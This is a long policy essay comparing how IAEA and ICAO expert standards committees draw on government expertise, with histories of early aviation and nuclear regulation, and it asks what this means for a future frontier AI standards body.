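# Nuclear and aviation expertise began in the state, frontier AI expertise in companies: what this changes for expert standards committees

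## How nuclear and aviation standards committees work, and what governments bring to them

Two intergovernmental bodies issue the international safety rules for nuclear power and civil aviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for reactors, radiation sources, radioactive waste and the transport of radioactive material. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopts technical rules called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which cover subjects from pilot licensing to crash investigation. At both bodies, expert standards committees do much of the technical work. These are standing groups of specialists, most of them government nominees, who draft or approve the rules before the organisation's leadership gives final consent.

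Proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now regularly refer to ICAO and the IAEA. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an organisation to set international safety standards for such models, and included both bodies among its precedents. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of commissioned case studies with the company's own conclusions, has a chapter on each. An AI body modelled on either would need government nominees who understand the technology. When the nuclear and aviation committees took shape, governments could draw on expertise from weapons programmes, armed forces and state laboratories, whereas frontier AI expertise developed inside companies. How much this matters depends on what the committees do and what role government experts play in them.

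### How the IAEA makes a safety standard

IAEA safety standards come in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals, a single short document, states the principles. Safety Requirements specify what states and operators must do to meet those principles, using "shall". Safety Guides recommend ways of doing it, using "should". All of them go through much the same procedure, which the IAEA manual *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) sets out in numbered steps.

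Step 1 is a proposal. Somebody notices a gap or an outdated text, and an IAEA technical officer takes charge of a Document Preparation Profile, which gives a working title, the reason for the document, and a list of the committees that should review it. Colleagues check the profile internally at step 2. The specialist committees and the Commission on Safety Standards, the senior group above them, then review it before anyone starts drafting the document.

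The IAEA has five safety committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport, waste, and emergency preparedness and response. A separate Nuclear Security Guidance Committee deals with theft and sabotage, and it also helps review the many safety documents that touch on these subjects. When the agency proposed to revise its 2015 requirements for nuclear and radiological emergencies, its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) listed all six committees as reviewers.

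According to slides from the IAEA (2025), the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, drafts the standards with outside experts. The committees then comment on the draft. At step 8 of the process, the Secretariat sends the draft to every member state for comment, revises it, and returns it to the committees. If they approve it, the Commission on Safety Standards endorses it. The Director General gives final approval to Safety Guides, while the 35-state Board of Governors approves Requirements and Fundamentals.

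The committees work at a deliberate pace. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* for a guide on "regulatory experience feedback" (how a regulator learns from its own record) dates from November 2023. Member states had until 30 April 2025, about seventeen months later, to comment on the draft, which then still needed a second committee reading, endorsement and approval. WNTI's *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States* gives that deadline. It is a notice to members of the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an association of firms that move radioactive material. The formal invitation to comment goes to governments, so a company that wants a change normally works through its own government or through an association that observes one of the committees.

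Any IAEA member state may nominate an expert to the safety committees, so unlike ICAO's commission, they have no fixed number of seats. The Director General appoints the members of the Commission on Safety Standards, who are senior officials responsible for their own countries' safety rules.

The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, and they bind a state in any project it carries out with the agency's help. Otherwise a state may adopt them, adapt them or decline to use them. Under the agency's Fundamentals, regulating safety is a national responsibility, a principle the IAEA repeated at the start of its 2023 proposal. Many national regulators still base their rules on the standards, and the agency's review missions assess a state's regulator or plants against them when the state invites an inspection.

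### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO works on a larger scale, managing over 12,000 standards and recommended practices across nineteen annexes to the Chicago Convention (the 1944 treaty that founded the organisation) and six companion sets of procedures. ICAO says they usually take about two years to go from first proposal to adoption.

ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the idea for a new rule may come from an accident investigation, an ICAO Assembly, a regional body, a single state or a company. Once ICAO has accepted the idea into its work programme, a panel takes it up. ICAO has around twenty panels, on subjects such as airworthiness, dangerous goods, meteorology and remotely piloted aircraft, and each elects a chair from among its members. ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission (Doc 7984)* (sixth edition, 2024) sets out their rules of procedure.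 States and international organisations, including those that represent industry, nominate panel members, so an engineer from an aircraft manufacturer may well help to write the first draft of a standard.

The panel's proposal goes to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, which is responsible for seventeen of the nineteen annexes. The treaty requires commissioners to have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics". States nominate them, and the ICAO Council, the organisation's governing body, appoints them for three years. They meet for three nine-week sessions a year, each with a three-week recess in the middle, so the job is close to full-time. ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* lists nineteen commissioners as at 1 October 2026. Individual states, including China, France, Russia, Uganda and the United States, nominated seventeen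 of them, and two groups of European states, one of eight and one of seven, each nominated one jointly.

ICAO expects commissioners to act independently and in the interest of civil aviation as a whole, not for the state that nominated them. On paper, then, a government contributes its nominee's knowledge and judgement but does not tell the nominee how to vote. States and industry also send observers. IATA sends one for the airlines, ICCAIA for the manufacturers, IFALPA for the pilots and IFATCA for the air traffic controllers.

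On 12 June 2026 Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify two treaty amendments from 2016. Its ratification enlarged the commission from 19 to 21 members and the Council from 36 to 40 states, as ICAO announced three days later. Member states elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new Council seats on 20 November, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. The Council appoints the two additional commissioners, and the list of 1 October did not yet include them.

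ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews each proposal twice. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, describes a preliminary review, mostly of work from the panels, and a final review that considers comments from states and international organisations. Between the two, ICAO circulates the draft in a "State letter". Industry can also comment at this stage, according to *The making of a new ICAO Standard* on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation.

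The Council then votes on the amendment, and adoption requires a two-thirds majority. Under ICAO's timetable, member states receive an interim edition within two weeks. They have three months to register disapproval, and if a majority does so, the amendment does not take effect. Otherwise it becomes effective about four months after adoption and applicable four months after that. A state that does not intend to comply must notify ICAO of the "difference" at least one month before the amendment becomes applicable.

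An ICAO Standard binds every member state that has not formally filed a difference, and any state may file one. A Recommended Practice is weaker, since states undertake only to try to follow it. Opting out of a Standard can still have consequences, because the treaty obliges states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only where the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. If a country's requirements fall below that minimum, other states may refuse its aircraft. An IAEA standard, by contrast, generally has no force in a country until that country adopts it.

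### What a government's expert can bring

Companies also write standards together in industry consensus bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Committee places are open to company engineers, consultants, academics and some officials, and the engineers tend to do much of the drafting. ISO's members are national standards bodies, many of them private associations, and "consensus" there means that no important interest has a sustained objection. These bodies' standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Government experts may take part but have no special standing. ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, had already begun work on AI when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* appeared. Microsoft treats industry standards as the first of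 three layers of AI governance, with domestic regulation and international agreements building on them, and says industry's part is important because "AI is being pioneered by the private sector".

Even if company engineers can write a technical rule among themselves, a government's nominee might add at least five things. The same state may be much better placed to offer some of these than others.

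Design know-how is the ability to build and run the technology, gained by having done it. A good part of it is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had managed it from published papers alone; the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. A government that wants tacit knowledge therefore cannot get it by demanding more paperwork, and has to train, hire or borrow people instead.

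This matters to a standards committee because the person who notices a gap in a draft rule often knows about it from their own work. For example, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) proposed a guide on demonstrating the safety of innovative reactor designs, as states grew more interested in small modular reactors. Most of the world's operating experience is with water-cooled plants. A nominee who had spent years at a sodium-cooled test reactor would know from that work which of the usual assumptions no longer hold.

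Testing skill is the ability to devise a trial that shows whether a product behaves as its maker claims, run it, and interpret the result. A good tester does not need to be able to design the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration does not make batteries, but it burned many of them in tests at its technical centre in New Jersey and found that the fire-suppression systems in airliner cargo holds could not effectively control a lithium battery fire. In 2016 the ICAO Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft.

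Operating and accident records show how the technology has behaved in service. A manufacturer knows the history of its own products, but a state that licenses several manufacturers and investigates accidents involving all of them can compare their records. According to ICAO, its Accident Investigation Panel is to identify which kinds of serious incident could be precursors of the accidents that kill the most people. That task depends on such comparisons, because no single airline has enough near-misses to identify these precursors.

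Governments can also bring knowledge of threats from people who want the technology to fail or want to turn it on others. Some of this knowledge is public. ICAO's Navigation Systems Panel, for instance, works on the vulnerability of satellite navigation to radio interference, and anyone can read about jamming. But a state whose armed forces build jammers, or whose intelligence service follows those who do, knows more than has been published. The same goes for sabotage at nuclear plants, where safety and security measures can conflict (a door that must open in a fire can also let an intruder in). IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) for joint guidance on the overlap between safety and security went to the security committee as well as the five safety committees. Secrecy makes this knowledge hard to share. A nominee may know that a proposed protection is too weak but be unable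 to tell the committee why, so colleagues have to decide how far to trust the claim.

Finally, governments bring legal authority, which is the power to make a rule binding in their own countries, to order a firm to hand over its data, and to shut it down if it refuses. No company has this power. Officials who use it also learn which rules inspectors can enforce in practice. For example, one of the drafts in the 2025 WNTI notice was a guide on licensing nuclear installations, and the people who have granted, delayed and refused such licences work for governments.

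### The argument from where expertise began

The contrast between the two older technologies and frontier AI supports a simple argument about committees. In its plainest form it has five steps:

1. The know-how to build and run reactors and aircraft formed inside the state: in weapons programmes, armed forces and state laboratories.
2. The state kept that know-how after companies had taken over most of the building and operating.
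3. Government nominees could therefore judge a draft standard without relying on the firms that the standard would regulate.
4. The know-how behind frontier AI formed inside companies.
5. Government nominees to an AI standards committee therefore cannot judge a draft without relying on the firms that it would regulate.

A nominee who can judge a draft can tell whether a proposed limit is too loose, or whether a proposed test would catch the failure that everyone is worried about. When a manufacturer's representative says that a safeguard is technically impossible, this nominee has grounds to believe or doubt it. A nominee who doesn't rely on the firms may still consult them, and industry specialists routinely sit on ICAO's panels, but the nominee can check what the firms say against personal experience, a state laboratory's results, or another country's records. The argument concerns decisions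 like the IAEA's first reactor codes and ICAO's early choice of a landing system.

The argument that government nominees will depend on companies because the expertise began there also needs two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that governments have not since acquired the expertise by recruiting people or doing the work themselves. The second is that judging a draft standard requires design know-how, and that a nominee without it cannot compensate with testing skill, accident records, intelligence reports or the power to demand answers.

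## Aviation, 1903 to 1958: military and state laboratories beside private manufacturers

Aviation expertise began only partly in the state. Private inventors worked out how to build an aeroplane, and private companies went on to build most aeroplanes. Armed forces were the companies' main customers, and state laboratories did much of the testing. When ICAO's predecessor began choosing technical standards in 1946, governments could therefore send people who had spent decades testing, buying and flying aircraft, but fewer who had designed them.

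### Private makers, military buyers and state laboratories

The US War Department gave Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, a national research body in Washington, $50,000 to build a flying machine. In December 1903 Langley launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac River with a pilot aboard, and it fell into the water. Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk in a machine they had paid for themselves. *Model Research* (Roland, 2024), an official NASA history, describes how many Americans took the brothers for mere bicycle mechanics, although they had worked out their design in a wind tunnel.

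Armies soon became the main buyers of aircraft. The US Army bought its first aeroplane from the Wrights in 1909, and between 1940 and 1945 American industry built about 300,000 military aircraft. Armies had to write specifications, test prototypes and maintain the aircraft they bought, so their officers learned a great deal about machines they could not have designed themselves.

Britain went further towards state design. According to Wonders of World Aviation, a 1930s magazine, anyone in Britain with the money could at first build a flying machine. But the army also had its own factory at Farnborough, which began with balloons and later, as the Royal Aircraft Factory, designed several of the aeroplanes that British pilots flew in the First World War. Private makers resented the competition. By 1918 the government had turned the site into the Royal Aircraft Establishment, which concentrated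 on research and testing. In 1913 the War Office had set up an inspection department to check materials and workmanship on army aircraft in private factories. The department later inspected civil aircraft too.

The British government founded an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1909 for research. A statement to Parliament, reprinted in the second volume of NASA's *Model Research*, limited the committee to problems that the Navy and Army construction departments sent it. Its duties did not include constructing or inventing.

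The United States copied some of the British wording when it created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in March 1915. Charles Walcott, Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, wanted a national laboratory. But a year earlier a congressman had asked whether such a laboratory would grow into another great bureau, and the plan had died in committee. This time Walcott requested only a committee and $5,000 a year. His allies added the proposal to a naval spending bill, which passed on the last day of the session.

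The one real dispute was over who should sit on the committee. Walcott's draft allowed up to seven of the fourteen members to come from outside government. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, wanted three of ten, because he thought private interests "must be more or less commercial". They settled on five of twelve. The seven government members came from the Army, the Navy, the Weather Bureau, the Bureau of Standards and the Smithsonian. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *3 Mar 1915*, the committee first met in the office of the Secretary of War and chose an Army general as its temporary chairman.

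NACA eventually got its laboratory and built the best wind tunnels of their day. By 1958 it had published more than 16,000 reports. One of them, from 1933, gave measurements of 78 related wing sections, so any manufacturer could pick one and know how it would lift and when it would stall. NACA was highly skilled at testing, but manufacturers still had to turn a wing section into an aeroplane that an airline would buy.

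NACA owned its wind tunnels but was not independent of its clients. In Roland's account, industry was absent from NACA's councils at first but later dominated them, and the committee's fear for its budget led to "deference to clients". Roland admits that he noticed NACA's failings more readily than its virtues, so his verdict may be harsh. But if he is even half right, a state laboratory is not enough to produce nominees who judge firms' claims independently, and somebody also has to protect the laboratory's choice of what to study.

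### Who wrote the first flight rules

The first international rules for flying came out of the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. The commission that drafted them consisted largely of officers and politicians. Its American members were an Army general, Mason Patrick, and a rear admiral, Harry Knapp. Britain sent Jack Seely, a general who was also a minister at the Air Ministry, and Frederick Sykes, who had just stepped down as chief of the air staff. There was little airline industry to consult, since Britain only allowed civil flying again that May.

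The resulting Paris Convention recognised each state's sovereignty over the air above it and required a certificate of airworthiness for aircraft on international flights. It also created a permanent commission to update the technical rules. Albert Roper, a French airman who helped draft the Convention, ran the commission's secretariat between the wars. In 1945 he became secretary-general of PICAO, ICAO's provisional predecessor, according to the FAA's *The CAA, PICAO, and the Establishment of International Aviation Standards*.

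PICAO's chairman, Edward Warner, who appointed him, had an even more mixed career. Warner had been chief physicist at NACA's laboratory, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Navy's assistant secretary for aeronautics, editor of a trade magazine and a civil regulator. It is hard to say whether his expertise came from the state or from outside it.

Domestic regulation in the United States came later, and the industry wanted it. In the early 1920s the federal government did not check who flew or what they flew. Reckless flyers in surplus warplanes gave aviation a bad name with passengers, banks and insurers, and the leading manufacturers and operators lobbied for federal licensing. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department the power to license pilots, certify aircraft and equip airways with lights and radio. The department had little aeronautical research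 capacity of its own, so it used the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory.

Until the 1950s, separate authorities controlled civil and military flights in the same airspace, which became dangerous as traffic grew. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In April 1958 an Air Force fighter and an airliner collided near Las Vegas, killing 49, and a month later a military jet trainer hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August. The act put a new civilian body, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), in charge of airspace for both civil and military aircraft, and allowed the armed forces to lend it officers. Its first administrator, Elwood Quesada, was a retired Air Force general. NACA became the core of NASA in the same year.

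### One handbook of metal strengths

An engineer who designs a wing has to know how much load the metal will bear, but two plates of the same alloy differ slightly in strength, even when they come from the same mill. If the engineer designs to the average strength, about half the plates will be weaker than the design assumes. If every firm chooses its own margin below the average, a regulator has to argue with each firm separately about whether its margin is adequate.

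In 1937 a joint committee of the US Army, the Navy and the Commerce Department issued the bulletin ANC-5, a common set of figures for the strength of aircraft materials. Rice and Rubadue, who managed its modern successor one after the other, pieced together its history from old minutes and drafts. The 1938 edition covered wood as well as steel, aluminium and magnesium alloys. The Department of Defense's *Strength of Metal Aircraft Elements* (1955), a later edition, states that the purpose was to "eliminate the necessity for referring to different handbooks".

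The government controlled the committee at first. In May 1946 it had three members from the Army and Navy and two from the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), then the civil regulator, one of whom was chairman. Five visitors came from the aluminium producers Alcoa and Reynolds, and the chairman said he wanted aircraft makers at the next meeting too. By October 1947 attendance had reached 37, including manufacturers and suppliers of metal and fasteners.

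The handbook now gives two main kinds of statistical design value. An A-basis value is a strength that at least 99% of the material will equal or exceed, with 95% confidence. A B-basis value is a strength that at least 90% will equal or exceed, also with 95% confidence. If the minimum in the purchasing specification is lower than the calculated A value, the handbook lists that minimum instead. Designers use A-basis values where the failure of a single part would make the whole structure fail, and B-basis values where other parts could take over the load.

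Suppose that a laboratory pulls 100 specimens of an alloy until they break. Their mean strength is 70 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch), with a standard deviation of 2 ksi. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the design value is

design value = mean − *k* × standard deviation

where *k* is a "tolerance factor" from statistical tables. If the engineer knew the true mean and spread of all the metal that the mills would ever produce, *k* would be 2.326 for the 99% level and 1.282 for the 90% level. These are simply the points on the bell curve that 99% and 90% of values exceed. But 100 specimens may by luck be stronger or more uniform than the rest. The 95% confidence requirement allows for this by raising *k* to 2.684 and 1.527, which gives:

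- A-basis: 70 − 2.684 × 2 = 64.6 ksi
- B-basis: 70 − 1.527 × 2 = 66.9 ksi

The table shows the penalty for testing fewer specimens when the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Specimens | *k* for A | A-basis value | *k* for B | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.981 | 62.0 ksi | 2.355 | 65.3 ksi |
| 100 | 2.684 | 64.6 ksi | 1.527 | 66.9 ksi |
| No limit | 2.326 | 65.3 ksi | 1.282 | 67.4 ksi |

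A firm with only ten specimens would have to assume an A-basis strength 2.6 ksi lower than a firm with a hundred would. A simple part in tension would then need about 4% more metal to carry the same load.

If the strengths do not follow a known curve, the engineer needs far more tests. One method uses the weakest specimen's strength as the A-basis value. The chance that *n* random specimens all come from the strongest 99% of the metal is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 specimens, so the method needs at least that many. A B-basis value needs only 29.

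A large manufacturer could break 299 pieces of aluminium on its own, but it could not sample the whole supply. An aircraft maker had access only to the metal it bought, and a mill only to the metal it made. Testing a hundred pieces from one plate reveals little about next month's plate, so the modern rules require specimens from several production batches. By pooling results, the committee could set one value for an alloy and have the Army, the Navy and the civil regulator all accept it, which no single firm could have arranged, however good its laboratory.

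The state brought the data together and paid for the analysis. Metal producers came to supply much of the data, and the state did not have to run every test. From 1954 the Air Force paid the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research contractor, to review and compile the figures. In March 1959 the armed forces' handbook MIL-HDBK-5 replaced ANC-5. The Armed Forces Supply Support Center's *Strength of metal aircraft elements* (1959) describes the new handbook as a joint effort of the Defense Department and the FAA.

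Until 1967, according to Rice and Rubadue, the procedures for analysing test results were scattered across old minutes, statistics textbooks and company reports. Two Battelle staff then compiled the procedures, each of which the committee had approved, into a single set of guidelines. The committee took about ten years to agree on rules for fracture toughness, a measure of how well a metal resists crack growth.

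In 1997 the Air Force sharply cut its funding for the handbook, and Battelle recruited six companies, including Boeing and Alcoa, to pay $30,000 a year each. The FAA took over government oversight in 2003 and renamed the handbook MMPDS, for Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization. By 2014 the paying group had grown to 31 companies from eight countries. Industry's money had become essential, but a government steering group still worked alongside one run by the companies.

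### From a radio beam to an ICAO standard

The ANC-5 committee wrote rules for one country, but the instrument landing system (ILS) shows how the same mix of expertise reached an international committee. ILS uses radio to guide pilots landing in fog. A localizer beam shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's line, a sloping glide-path beam shows whether it is too high or too low, and marker beacons under the approach show how far it has to go.

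In 1920 the US Army's Air Service asked for a radio signal that would guide aircraft along a chosen course, and the Bureau of Standards built a prototype. According to NIST's *Development of the Visual-Type Airway Radio-Beacon System*, the work lapsed until 1926, partly because mail pilots enjoyed the adventure of flying without such help. The Commerce Department then paid for a civil version. In September 1929 James Doolittle, an Army pilot who later chaired NACA, landed with a hood over his cockpit, using the Bureau's localizer and an altimeter. The Bureau's engineers Harry Diamond and Francis Dunmore added a sloping radio beam, and in September 1931 another pilot landed by radio guidance alone.

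Over the next six years almost everyone interested in the problem tried to improve on this. *The Status of Instrument Landing Systems* (Jackson, 1937) compared the results for the US government. The Army had developed a simple system at Wright Field, and the Bureau of Air Commerce began installing it at 36 airports but never finished, mainly because most airlines thought it too imprecise for commercial use. The pilot had to judge height by an altimeter that could be wrong by 40 feet in either direction.

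A German landing system made by Lorenz also had trouble when government engineers tested it at Indianapolis. American pilots found the course too wide, and the glide path dived towards the ground near the end of the runway. The engineers blamed mainly the vertical polarisation of the radio waves (the direction in which they vibrate), perhaps made worse by steel in the concrete. Meanwhile, United Air Lines took over equipment that the Bureau of Standards had installed at Oakland and improved it with Bendix, a radio manufacturer. Airline, Army, Navy and government pilots made about 3,000 hooded landings with the improved equipment during 1936 and 1937.

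By October 1937, the major airlines, two federal agencies and a joint radio committee had agreed on the essential elements of a standard instrument landing system. A private firm, the International Telephone Development Company, designed and built the Indianapolis installation under government contract, according to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *The CAA-RTCA Instrument Landing System*. The armed forces took over the project during the Second World War. Captions in *Series of ITT Glide Path developments*, on the engineering-history wiki ETHW, show that the Army Signal Corps chose the company's glide path after a competitive evaluation. The military version, SCS-51, used higher frequencies to reduce static and straighten the course.

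The standard that ICAO adopted in 1949 was only partly the Army's work. A civil state laboratory had invented the basic arrangement, airlines had rejected the Army's first design, and a company had built much of the equipment. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives the Army too much credit by calling it "this army standard".

International selection began in the autumn of 1946 with equipment demonstrations. The *Report of the Cot Division* (1948) records that PICAO's members attended them in Britain from 9 to 26 September, in the United States from 7 to 26 October, and then in Canada for two days. At the CAA's experimental station in Indianapolis, visitors from 60 countries, by the FAA's count, saw the American landing and air traffic control equipment. A special radio meeting then sat in Montreal for more than three weeks. On 23 November it recommended ILS as the world standard for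 landing, together with an American short-range navigation beacon.

The foreword to an early edition of ICAO's *Aeronautical Telecommunications*, the annex that contains the standard, says that representatives of 29 states and of international aircraft operators analysed the competing systems. Most of those states had not developed a landing system, but their experts could watch the equipment work, question the engineers and compare the systems. Testing skill and flying experience were very useful for this task, which weakens the assumption that only people with design know-how can judge a draft standard. But somebody had to organise the demonstrations, and the American and British governments had the airfields, equipment and staff to do so.

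Governments also had commercial interests. The CAA sent technical missions to Turkey and six Latin American countries to prepare the way for American navigation aids, and Britain had reservations about details of the Montreal report. A government expert who did not depend on any manufacturer might still favour the home country's equipment. The participation of several states gave some protection against this bias.

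The recommendation then went through another specialist meeting and the Air Navigation Commission before the ICAO Council adopted the annex on 30 May 1949. It came into force on 1 April 1950. The first edition of ICAO's *Aeronautical Telecommunications* (1950) also specified ground-controlled approach, a wartime invention in which a controller follows the aircraft on radar and talks the pilot down. Each state decided which of its airports needed the equipment. ILS has lasted well. *Thoughts on ILS Sustainability and Strategic Aspects* (Berz, 2026), presented at an ICAO workshop in Lima in September 2026, includes a slide headed "ILS Forever?".

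### Britain's Air Registration Board

Britain tried to transfer responsibility for airworthiness to the aviation industry. *Private Flying in Great Britain* (1934) reported that the air minister had appointed a committee under Lord Gorell in 1933 to consider whether the Air Ministry could relax its control of private flying. Section 2 of the *Air Navigation Act 1936* allowed the minister to delegate functions to a body representing aircraft operators, constructors and insurers.

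The Air Registration Board started work on 1 April 1937. The National Archives' *Records of the Air Registration Board* lists four operators, four constructors and four insurers, all chosen by their own trades, plus a professional pilot and a representative of the general public. Including insurers had a precedent in shipping, where Lloyd's Register had long surveyed ships for the people who insured them. Insurers pay when an aircraft crashes, so they have a reason to resist a manufacturer who is in a hurry. On paper, then, a body could judge whether aircraft were safe without being controlled by government nominees.

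In practice the state remained closely involved. A February 1937 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, says that the Air Registration Board was responsible for aircraft with fewer than ten passengers, while the Air Ministry kept responsibility for larger ones. Even for small aircraft, the board only recommended certificates to the minister, according to *Extract from A Wrack Behind* (2016). The board began with a very small staff. *Lord Kings Norton and the Air Registration Board, Part 2* (2016) says that by early 1938 it could propose changes to the requirements and had cautiously started to investigate the design of prototypes. Harold Roxbee Cox, who became its chief technical officer that year, came from the state laboratory at Farnborough, according to Cranfield University's *Air Registration Board*.

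The board's independence from government also had a financial cost. Hansard (1950) records that a later inquiry, the Helmore Committee, wanted public funds to cover the board's annual deficits and the minister to appoint its members. The board survived until the Civil Aviation Authority took over its work in 1972, so for some 35 years a major aviation country relied on a body with strong industry representation for much of its airworthiness work.

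The board's hardest case was the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, whose design it had examined before the aircraft entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Engineers at the state laboratory in Farnborough put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland's own test section had lasted several times longer because the company had overloaded it in an earlier strength test, which inadvertently made the metal around the weak points more resistant to fatigue. A government regulator might well have accepted the same test, since engineers everywhere still knew little about fatigue in pressurised cabins. But finding the mistake took a state laboratory with a spare Comet and a tank large enough to hold its fuselage.

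## Nuclear power, 1942 to the 1980s: knowledge that began as a state monopoly

Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, as part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. For the next twelve years the US government controlled reactors, their fuel and most of the information about them. Nuclear power is therefore the best case for the argument that government nominees can judge a draft standard because the know-how began in the state. Even in this case, many of the people with the know-how worked for companies and universities.

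### The monopoly and its contractors

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that produced or used it. It also created a class of secret called "restricted data", required security checks on everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors, and severely limited cooperation with other countries. Mazuzan and Walker, in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), an official history of early nuclear regulation, note the irony that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this monopoly after spending their careers fighting big government.

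The AEC's main job was to make weapons. At the end of 1946, it inherited the Manhattan Project's sites and the contractors who ran them. Du Pont had built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and General Electric took them over in 1946. Union Carbide ran the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The AEC kept this arrangement because hiring all the scientists and engineers itself would have caused long delays, and none of the commissioners much wanted to do so.

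The government owned the reactors at Hanford, but the engineers who knew the practical details of running them were likely to be General Electric employees. The law could stop those engineers from publishing anything, but General Electric still ended up with experienced reactor staff.

### What a blueprint leaves out

Congress could keep documents secret, but, as Collins found with lasers, documents alone may not be enough to build from. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined whether this was true of nuclear weapons. They used the historical record of how the weapons developed and spread, and the recollections of people who had designed them.

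One of their examples comes from the start of the Manhattan Project, when physicists thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In a summary of the study for The Independent, they recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

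Espionage provides a rougher test. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), a collection that reprints the study, recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, with a detailed diagram, in June 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949. The four-year gap does not prove much by itself, because even with the diagram the Soviet Union had to build reactors and make plutonium. The Los Alamos staffing is better evidence because it concerns design.

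MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented", and a later programme would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it. Designers have a reason to tell sociologists that their skills are irreplaceable, particularly in the early 1990s, when the United States had stopped testing and the laboratories' future was uncertain. But that motive can't explain the Los Alamos physicists' mistake about the engineering, which they made long before anyone had budgets to defend.

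If the conclusion is right, a state that created a field can still lose its expertise within a generation unless it keeps people doing the work. The same reasoning suggests that a company can acquire the expertise by having its own people do the work, which is how the American reactor industry began.

### How companies learned to build reactors

Companies started learning about power reactors before they could legally own one. In 1946 Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers sent young engineers to Oak Ridge to help design an experimental power reactor. The AEC cancelled the project a year later, but one of the Westinghouse engineers, Nunzio Palladino, chaired the US nuclear regulator in the 1980s.

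From 1951 the AEC gave security clearances to technical staff from interested firms and let them study its reactor data. In return, each group had to report on whether its preferred reactor was feasible. Monsanto studied a sodium-cooled reactor that would produce plutonium for sale to the government and electricity for sale to the public. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical studied a breeder, which makes more fuel than it burns. These studies took time because the companies first had to learn the technology.

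Westinghouse learned far more by building a reactor for the Navy. Captain Hyman Rickover wanted to power submarines with a pressurised-water reactor. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat from the core without boiling and passes it to a separate loop of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. Westinghouse developed the reactor with Rickover's group at the AEC's Bettis laboratory in Pittsburgh. A land-based prototype started up in March 1953 and generated power in May.

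The AEC then asked Rickover and Westinghouse to build a civilian power station of the same type at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The AEC owned the reactor, as the law required. The Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine, ran the plant and paid the AEC for steam. Shippingport started up in December 1957 with an electrical capacity of 60 megawatts. According to Mazuzan and Walker, it cost more than private industry was prepared to spend, even though the design was relatively advanced. The plant gave water-cooled reactors a large head start over other types, mainly because the Navy had already paid for much of the development.

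By then Congress had ended the monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under AEC licence and gave them access to previously secret information, though the government still supplied the fuel. George Norris, the congressional lawyer who drafted much of the act, took its licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, which the government used to license radio stations.

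### Teller's committee and the exclusion formula

State experts began to work on reactor safety years before there was an industry to regulate. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under Edward Teller. The committee reviewed the government's own reactors.

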